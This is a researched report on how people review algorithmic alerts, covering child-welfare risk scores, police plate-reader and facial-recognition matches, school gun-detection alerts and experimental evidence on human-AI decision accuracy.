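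The study is retrospective, so the researchers couldn't vary the workers' training or access to records to see which mattered. They point out that showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so better evidence from real calls is unlikely. The researchers had some connection to the tool's makers. They thank collaborators at the county's human services department, and Chouldechova has published with Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, whom the county hired to build the tool.

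### Do scores make children safer?

The strongest evidence on this comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which analyses a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about six workers there discuss most reports the next weekday morning and send about 30% for investigation. Their tool uses the family's history, but not the new allegation, to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years.

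From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could see the tool's scores for some families, chosen at random, but not for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams didn't have to look at the scores or follow them, but their notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Hospital visits for injuries averaged 0.21 per child when the teams couldn't see the children's scores. The average was 0.06 lower, a 29% reduction, when the scores were available. The size of this benefit is uncertain, with a range of roughly 6% to 51% based on the standard error. Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were rare and showed no clear change.

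This result covers the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, whose later hospital records covered at least eight months. Grimon and Mills had not specified that group in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely, but they report that their main hospital results hold for the full sample. They also found no difference in visits that abuse should not affect, such as those for cancer, which makes it less likely that families were just avoiding hospitals.

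When the teams had the scores, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11%, compared with 6% without the tool.

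Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could give more thought to the new report. With the tool, the teams more often noted siblings, custody and whether a concern was new. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty. The meetings didn't get measurably shorter, so the tool didn't increase review capacity.

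Something similar may have happened in Allegheny. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated more of the calls whose correct score was high, apparently even when the fault kept that score from being displayed. The displayed score can't explain the increase in those cases. Perhaps having a score prompted workers to read the records more carefully, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

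The Colorado trial wasn't independent of the tool's makers. Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the tool, and the trial received support from a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein led.

### Other counties, other responses

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, in Northampton County, which found a different response. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

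The Northampton supervisors therefore acted on high scores, while the Colorado teams seem to have used the score mainly to think about other information. There were reportedly fewer bad outcomes in both trials, but some of the fall in later reports in Northampton might follow directly from the extra foster placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report. The fall also doesn't establish whether those children were better off.

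The effect of a score may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation kept afternoon teams from seeing the scores that morning teams could see. Teams with access investigated fewer low-risk families and sent some others to a less intrusive assessment. These effects were small and weakened over time, even though workers consulted the tool increasingly often. The workers may have learned from the tool, or got used to looking at the score and then disregarding it.

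The evidence for these effects is weak because nobody assigned reports at random. Morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, a difference larger than the effects the researchers were trying to measure. The researchers couldn't compare how the two sessions changed once the tool arrived, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning sessions from afternoon ones before then. They explain this later in their draft, but the abstract still describes that method.

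### Would the score do better alone?

Every county in these studies kept a person involved in the decision, and Colorado law prevented counties there from relying on the score alone. The state requires an investigation when a first report clearly alleges sexual abuse, but the child might have no history and so a low score. A family with a long history might have a score of 20 even if the new complaint doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

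Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the control group, whose workers had decided without the tool. Where the workers' decision matched this rule, the researchers used the child's actual hospital record. Where the workers had investigated a child whose score was outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the software.

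The researchers couldn't know how much an investigation would have helped the children whom the score would have picked but the workers passed over. They tried a range of values, and for the realistic ones, the teams with the tool did slightly better than the software alone. The difference was well within the margin of error, so the software might have done as well. Because this comparison was calculated rather than tested in a third arm of the trial, it also depends on the assumption that investigations help every child equally.

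They also considered a rule like Allegheny's, requiring an investigation whenever a child scored 20. Without the tool, teams had missed some badly harmed children in this group. With it, the high-scoring children they didn't investigate came to little more harm than average, so the rule would have helped less. The rule would also have increased investigations by about a fifth in a county that already lacked the capacity to visit everyone.

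Haim and Vaithianathan are more favourable to the score. In their data, a policy based on it would have predicted removals from home better than the workers' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate by default when the score is high, unless a team gives reasons not to. But the model was trained to predict removals, so this comparison favours it. The workers had to judge whether the allegation met the legal standard, and the tool didn't use the allegation.

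### Racial gaps

In Allegheny, 13.5% of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports made between 2010 and September 2019, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. They compared the gap between reports about Black and white children before and after the county began using the tool.

| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Reduction |
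| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated, all reports | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Investigated, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| A child removed from home within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The last result is the least certain because it meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. The overall gap in investigations also widened again in later years. The reduction lasted for calls with the highest scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the rule that a supervisor must approve closing such calls. Recommendations also changed bail decisions in Kentucky.

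A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated. Among high-scoring reports, the tool increased investigations, and the pattern suggests that it mostly added white families whom workers had previously passed over. That would do little to address the concern that the county investigates too many Black families. The share of reports that workers closed but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families.

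These results come from comparing two periods, so another change around 2016 could have contributed, although the researchers found no sign that the gap was already narrowing. A county-commissioned evaluation published in 2019 also suggested that decisions became more accurate, particularly for white children, but it had little power to detect effects. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the three researchers on the 2026 article, disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting.

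In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny's workers with the software instead of with the workers' own past decisions. They looked at what would have happened if the tool had made the choices, and concluded that the workers reduced its racial disparities. Haim and Vaithianathan cite this study as evidence that staff may deliberately soften a tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The two findings don't conflict, because the racial gap can be smaller when workers use the tool than when the workers or the tool decide alone.

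In the Colorado trial, workers without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while workers with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial had Black recorded as their race, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

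### Poor families and biased records

Critics argue that these tools extend the surveillance of poor families and use technology to avoid deeper problems. Allegheny's score draws on records of public welfare, jail, the courts and behavioural health. Getting drug treatment through a public programme may therefore raise a mother's score and make her family look more dangerous, while a richer mother who pays a private clinic may leave no record.

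De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate families from poor neighbourhoods as families from richer ones. This is evidence that workers didn't apply the label more strictly to poor families, but it doesn't show whether poor families get the label too often.

In Colorado, the estimated fall in harm was larger for children whose families received food stamps than for other children, though this difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills also calculated that relying only on the score would have led to disproportionate investigation of low-income and Hispanic families, which the workers avoided. This partly supports the score's critics, but it also suggests that people limit the damage when they can depart from the score.

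Results elsewhere are mixed, according to Haim and Vaithianathan's review of other research. One study of several counties in the same state found that after such tools were introduced, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties, while disparities fell in others. A study of 121 counties found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. Both studies examined tools used after an agency had decided to investigate.

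The other main objection is that the records reflect the agency's own past behaviour. A model trained to predict removals learns which children the agency has removed, and those aren't necessarily the children who were in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Allegheny's model doesn't use race, but it could still learn such a bias, as Amsterdam's first model seems to have done with nationality.

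The best reply uses outcomes the agency doesn't control. In Colorado, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and this held across racial, ethnic and income groups. The scores therefore contain real information about danger. They could still be somewhat too high for one group. Hospital records may themselves be biased, since several studies suggest doctors more readily report possible abuse when the child is Black.

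Defenders also argue that the fair comparison is with unaided workers, whose decisions already showed a racial gap. This is a good argument against returning to the old system, but it doesn't address the objection that the county investigates too many families overall, because the tool leaves the number of investigations about the same. The tool also can't affect who gets reported to the hotline.

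### The tool today

Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for one, partly for reasons of racial equity.

Allegheny has kept its tool. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, an undated summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the tool as in use since 2016. The summary gives larger reductions in racial gaps than the 2026 article does, with an 83% reduction for investigations of the highest-risk reports, compared with 65% in the article. For removals, it gives a 73% reduction, compared with 48% in the article, though the summary's figure covers only families the county investigated.

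The county has changed the tool several times since the fault. The score now predicts only whether a child will be removed from home within two years. When a call falls under the high-risk rule, the worker sees a notice instead of a number and still needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. Since November 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended closing some calls about older children, but the worker can send those calls for investigation without a supervisor's approval.

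De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers hired after 2016 would correct a faulty score as well as those who had learned the job without scores. No study described here has tested this, and after ten years many of the county's hotline workers have probably never worked without the score. The county could train new staff on past calls with the score hidden, though this would take hours away from live calls.

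## Police camera alerts: number plates, faces and suspected guns

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct a faulty score because they had the family's original records and time to read them. A police officer who gets a camera alert may have only seconds before the car or person is gone, and a mistake can leave an innocent driver or a teenager facing drawn guns. The check often looks easy, such as comparing a photograph of a number plate with a line of text, but an officer can do it correctly and still stop the wrong car. Police may also come after a reviewer has correctly cancelled an alert.

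### A correct reading of an outdated record

About 1,500 Los Angeles patrol cars have cameras that read the plates of the vehicles around them. Software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen, linked to a crime or connected with a missing person. A match triggers an alert on the car's computer. The officer then checks the reading, because the software sometimes misreads a letter, a digit or the state.

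The alert doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list, so the officer has to look that up to know how dangerous the driver might be. Officers often respond with what the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) calls a high-risk stop. They call for backup, a helicopter and a supervisor, draw their weapons and order the driver out of the car.

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers the department's automated license plate readers (ALPRs) in August and September 2025. The cameras read 210,568,103 plates in those two months. The in-car system raised about 50,000 alerts, many of them duplicates from several patrol cars at the same scene. The alerts concerned 5,911 different plates, or about 97 a day.

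| Recorded result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Match confirmed, no action taken | 4,575 |
| Match confirmed, recorded action inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicle recovered | 337 |
| Match confirmed, vehicle not stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to an arrest | 68 |

These figures add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap. The inspector general warns that the figures are neither complete nor fully accurate. The software accepts only one outcome per alert and enters "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. A second set of cameras, on the roofs of about 140 cars, doesn't record outcomes.

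Many alerts led to no action partly because officers had limited capacity to review them. An officer may be on her way to another call or unable to turn round safely, and the alert loses most of its value once the car has driven off. Nobody knows how many of those 4,575 alerts were for cars that were actually stolen.

Press coverage reported an error rate of 32.3%. That figure matches 161 divided by 498, the sum of the 161 vehicles that were not stolen and the 337 that officers recovered. It is a fair measure only of how often the car was not stolen when officers followed an alert far enough to record one of those two results. The inspector general doesn't make clear whether the 68 arrest stops were separate from the 337 recoveries. If they were, the rate falls to 28%. Dividing the 161 by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7%, but that counts every alert nobody followed up as correct.

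It is also unclear how many of the 161 alerts led to a stop. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes all 161 people as "pulled over". The inspector general found only that officers had confirmed the matches and that "subsequent investigations" showed the vehicles were not stolen. Some of those investigations were probably traffic stops, but in others an officer might have found the car parked or learned over the radio that its owner had it back.

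Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest. The inspector general doesn't give this number for the 161, so the public can't tell how many people faced drawn guns over a car that wasn't stolen. The inspector general recommended a standard way of recording every stop that an alert prompts, which would supply the missing number.

The officers had confirmed that the camera read the plate correctly, but the record behind the alert was wrong. A plate can stay on a hot list after the police have recovered the car. In its reply, quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD blamed delays by other police forces and by owners. An entry in California's state database stays there until the agency that made it removes it. The county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically either. The LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days, which protects people from old records, but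 a car still missing on the fourth day may raise no alert.

Under department policy, officers are supposed to "attempt to verify" a record before they stop anyone. The inspector general doesn't say whether they did so in these 161 cases. Looking up the plate on the patrol car's computer might not have helped, because an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. To discover the mistake, someone has to ask the agency that listed the car or the car's owner. That can take several minutes, during which the officer may be following the car in traffic.

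The LAPD let its agreement with the camera company Flock Safety expire on 11 July 2026, a day after the date of the inspector general's report, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The department wanted clearer terms on privacy and data ownership. The decision suspended 138 pole-mounted cameras, but it does not address the kind of error behind the 161 alerts, which came from the patrol-car system supplied by another company, Axon.

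### When most of the readings are wrong

Flock's cameras sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024. According to the Roseville Police Department, the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of these (71%), and the other 416 were correct matches. The department also reports that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

Roseville's procedure has a check for each kind of error. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate, which should catch most misreads. She then asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car, which could catch an outdated record like those in Los Angeles. Officers look for the car, read its plate themselves and repeat the number to the dispatcher. They may stop the driver only after the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation.

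The city can manage this because it received about two such alerts a day. Los Angeles would have had to make nearly 50 times as many calls for its patrol-car alerts alone, although it also has many more staff. A force with too many alerts to check this way could put fewer plates on its list, or require the call only before a high-risk stop.

Flock disputes that Roseville is typical. According to the Davis Vanguard, a local news site, the company says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in the best conditions. Flock adds that Roseville's cameras were older, were mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and photographed only the backs of cars. The city chose that angle to avoid recording drivers' faces, but if Flock is right, the choice contributed to more false alerts.

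A standard California plate has seven characters. At 96% accuracy per character, the chance of reading all seven correctly is about 75% (0.96^7) if the errors are independent. In practice, a dirty or badly lit plate probably causes several errors at once, which would leave more plates with no errors. Most misreads match nothing on a hot list and raise no alert. But stolen cars are so rare in traffic that the few misreads that do match can easily outnumber the correct matches.

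Some false alerts also occur because police ask for alerts when only some of a plate's characters match. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* reproduces an explanation that officers like these alerts because they may have only part of a plate. Flock tries to train them to compare the full plate. Partial matching works well when a dispatcher at a desk checks the alert, but it demands a lot of an officer who is driving.

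Flock says performance in Roseville has improved since 2024, but the department hasn't confirmed this and says its later data are incomplete. A police supervisor said that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in one week of April 2025 were wrong. The cameras also failed to detect some cars that officers were looking for.

The procedure also corrected individual alerts but left their cause in place. The cameras kept reading a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 and flagged his car at least six times. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be causing the error, but the false alerts continued, so his safety depended on someone catching the same mistake every time.

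### A live match on a London street

Police use facial recognition in two ways, which people often conflate. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police already know and want to find. In a retrospective search, a detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database for similar faces. An officer can speak to the person after a live alert before deciding anything, but someone whose picture comes up in a retrospective search may be far away and unaware that it has.

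London's Metropolitan Police makes heavy use of live facial recognition. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar they are to those of people on the watchlist. The force typically sets the threshold for an alert at 0.64 and never below 0.6. When a face scores above the threshold, officers nearby see the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's facial data.

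In its 2025 annual report, the Metropolitan Police credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). There were 10 false alerts among more than three million faces (BBC, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). The railway police ran a smaller trial in 2026, with very different results.

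| | Metropolitan Police, one year | British Transport Police, six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0002% |
| Arrests from alerts | 962 | 0 |

The railway figures come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial raised one alert, which was false, and the system never correctly matched anyone on its watchlist. By the measure the Metropolitan Police prefers, the railway system was still slightly more accurate. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

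The London force's alerts had high precision. If each of the 962 arrests followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and the 10 false ones made up about 1% of them. No other system described so far has nearly as low a share of false alerts. The system's recall is unknown, because nobody can count the wanted people who walked past the cameras undetected.

An alert that is correct in this sense doesn't always concern someone the police want to arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026) reports 214 alerts and 121 arrests at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026. The police also identified 86 registered sex offenders to check that they were complying with their conditions, and arrested seven of them. If each person set off one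 alert, the arrests and checks together account for 200 of the 214 alerts, counting those seven once.

More recent annual figures are higher, at 4.2 million faces and over 1,100 arrests. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police commissioner said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that there had been 12 false alerts "last year" and that none had led to an arrest.

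Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the annual report were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant, but whether it is significant depends on the comparison group. If half of the people who walked past the cameras had been Black, and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 30% had been Black, that would happen about once in 600 times. A comparison with the make-up of the watchlist might support the force better, but ten cases are enough to raise a serious question, though not to settle it.

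### What an officer does with a doubtful match

A false alert can burden the person flagged even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that, of the ten people falsely flagged, officers left four alone and spoke briefly to the other six. The review worked as intended for those four, since they may never have known about the alert.

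In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist and on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man, according to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). They questioned him anyway, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

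The officers did notice the likely mistake, so this isn't quite automation bias. They seem to have expected the man to disprove the alert. Officers may have to explain letting a wanted man go, but they usually don't have to explain delaying an innocent man for a few minutes. A force could reduce the problem by telling officers that their own doubt is enough reason to end the stop.

Training matters because so much depends on the officers' judgement. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the Metropolitan Police doesn't refresh its training on live facial recognition or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force's use "reasonable" overall.

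Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. They had argued that the policy, adopted in September 2024, gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The Local Government Lawyer reports that the court found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

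The commissioner described the ruling as a finding that the force uses the technology lawfully and with strong safeguards, but the court considered a narrower question. Holgate and Farbey wrote that they were not concerned with the merits of live facial recognition. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use it and did not argue that it was disproportionate. Thompson had settled his original claim about his own stop and received a payment, so the judges did not have to decide whether the officers had checked the match properly. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions open.

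Big Brother Watch has backed an attempt to appeal. The government has announced a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could stop a force from using the technology, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*.

### A search that produces a suspect

Police arrested Robert Williams and Angela Lipps after retrospective searches. Detectives had weeks or months to investigate, so time pressure played little part in either arrest.

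In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's video returned several photographs, including an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The results came with a warning that they were only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

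The contractor was only repeating the software's comparison of a poor still with a licence photograph, so the line-up was not a second piece of evidence, though it looked like one. A search picks out the faces in a database that look most like the suspect, so a person who compares the same pictures will often agree with it, even when it is wrong. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the suspect. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten strangers.

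The detective didn't look for evidence beyond the picture, such as where Williams was at the time, which could have cleared him. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face recognition search or a line-up that follows directly from one. They now need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition had linked her to a woman on the bank's cameras. A detective reportedly compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and judged that her face, build and hair matched. Officers arrested her in July 2025. Her lawyer later obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

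Again, someone reviewed the match only by looking at more pictures of Lipps, without checking where she had been. Her bank records would have been as useful before the arrest as they were five months after it, and a phone call to her might have led the police to them. An officer on a London street at least has to face the person and hear her answer before making an arrest, but in Fargo nobody appears to have asked Lipps for her side until she had spent months in jail.

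The same risk exists when police search for cars. 404 Media mentions a woman who spent 13 days in jail after officers investigating a fatal hit-and-run searched Flock's records for a black Dodge Durango, the kind of car she drove.

Live cameras attract more public attention, but the British regulator was more worried about facial recognition searches. All three recommendations it marked urgent for the Metropolitan Police were about these searches. A police inspectorate has also suggested that British forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well facial recognition works as an investigative tool. The public therefore knows much less about wrong results from searches than about false alerts from live cameras.

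### The alert that reviewers had cancelled

Reviewers made the right decision within two minutes about a gun alert from Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in images from thousands of security cameras. Trained staff in the school system's central safety office either validate an alert and call the police, or cancel it. Principals and others also receive the alerts, but only for information.

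On the evening of 20 October 2025 the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
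| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him, told him to get on his knees, and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

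Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how this happened. The Banner reports that the principal got the alert as a text message, opened the linked video and paused to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the cancellation, which came as another text. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

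The principal was not responsible for deciding whether the alert was real, but had a picture of what might be a gun and no answer from the people who were, so calling the school's officer was understandable. The county's procedure relied on a principal either seeing the cancellation or reaching the safety office, and neither happened.

The police had the right information too. Ten of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the county police, and the department's liaison officer had taken part in the cancellation. Yet the officers went out to a "suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out the uncertainty of the original alert. Anyone who asked whether the safety office had validated the alert could have had an answer from 7:06 onwards.

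The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, train its staff and the police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format. Switching to the app is probably the most useful of these, provided that it shows a cancellation on the same screen as the picture. Training is less dependable because it relies on a frightened person remembering a procedure. The school system said it had trained administrators before it switched the software on, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

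Sending fewer copies would also help, but a principal who learns of a real gun at once can lock the doors without waiting for the central office. Staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, however, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Many more principals will get a picture of a harmless object and have to wait for someone else to dismiss it than will get a useful early warning. A school could keep the early warning and still avoid this failure if the police accepted Omnilert reports only from the safety office. Principals could still call 911 about anything they saw for themselves.

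School officials said at first that the software had worked as intended. In a narrow sense that is true, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for a person to judge. The company attributed the alert to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand.

Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias because the software responds to objects and movement and doesn't consider race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, since Amsterdam's first welfare model left out nationality but still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Finding out whether Omnilert has a similar problem would require comparing its false alerts across groups of students. Allen's grandfather also raised the possibility of human bias, asking whether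 the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white.

### A clarinet that passed review

In December 2025 a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a similar system, made by ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a rifle. ZeroEyes employs reviewers to check each image before the company alerts a school or the police, and one of them reportedly judged that the clarinet could be a real weapon. The student was wearing military-style clothes for a themed school day and was apparently holding the clarinet like a gun. Police went to the school and found no weapon.

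The Florida alert travelled exactly as it should have, so better messages between the reviewer, the school and the police would only have spread the mistake faster. The reviewer worked for the company and had the same image as the software, but didn't know that students had come to school in costume that day, which explained the image. A teacher in the building could have quickly told the reviewer about the costumes.

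ZeroEyes could ask a school about such things before it calls the police, but if there is a real gunman in the corridor, people might die while it waits for an answer. Even a small chance that the object is a rifle justifies sending officers. They could set out while someone at the school looks for the student, as long as the dispatcher tells them that the report comes from a camera and that nobody has seen a gun. Officers who know that have a reason to look at what the student is holding before they draw their weapons.

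## How well people review alerts: evidence from experiments

Unlike a single mistake such as the clarinet alert, controlled experiments can show how often reviewers go wrong, because the researchers know the right answer to every case. Many also test the person and the software separately. On average, people decide better with software than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Other experiments show that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as it is in most alert queues.

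### People and software, together and apart

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results vary. If reviewers score 70 out of 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of +0.5 would raise the average to 75. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

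People with software did better than people alone, by 0.64. The table compares them with the better of the two working alone.

| Experiments | Effect of combining people and software |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People alone did better than the software | +0.46 |
| Software alone did better than the people | −0.54 |

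The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Reviewing an alert is a decision between fixed options, so it belongs with the tasks that showed losses.

In two of the experiments, human review improved on the software's accuracy only when people were more accurate than the software on their own. Volunteers looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the software again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

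When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. A reviewer therefore improves on the software's accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. If the software is right 95% of the time, it makes five errors in every 100 decisions, so a reviewer who overrides ten of those decisions can at best match its accuracy.

An analyst who reviews fraud alerts has an easier job, because most of the alerts are false and she could hardly do worse than a company that declined every flagged payment. The loss of 0.54 is more relevant to a judge with a good risk score, and it fits the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they overrode.

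### Newer studies and studies of professionals

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is more relevant to language models that draft alert summaries than to most fraud filters. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional.

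Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither result is conclusive, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in other ways. The tests with fraud analysts and loan evaluators described earlier also gave mixed results.

The two analyses also disagree on whether the type of participant matters. Many experiments use crowdworkers, people paid small sums to do tasks online. The earlier analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. In the later one, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments on them may understate how much AI helps staff who know the work.

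Professionals do follow wrong advice, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research on London police officers using an earlier live facial recognition system. The officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

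### Why people miss rare things

An accurate system makes few errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for particular objects. When half of the pictures contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% of the pictures contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

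People also miss a larger share of targets in more realistic images when targets are rare. In an experiment Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searched luggage X-rays for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

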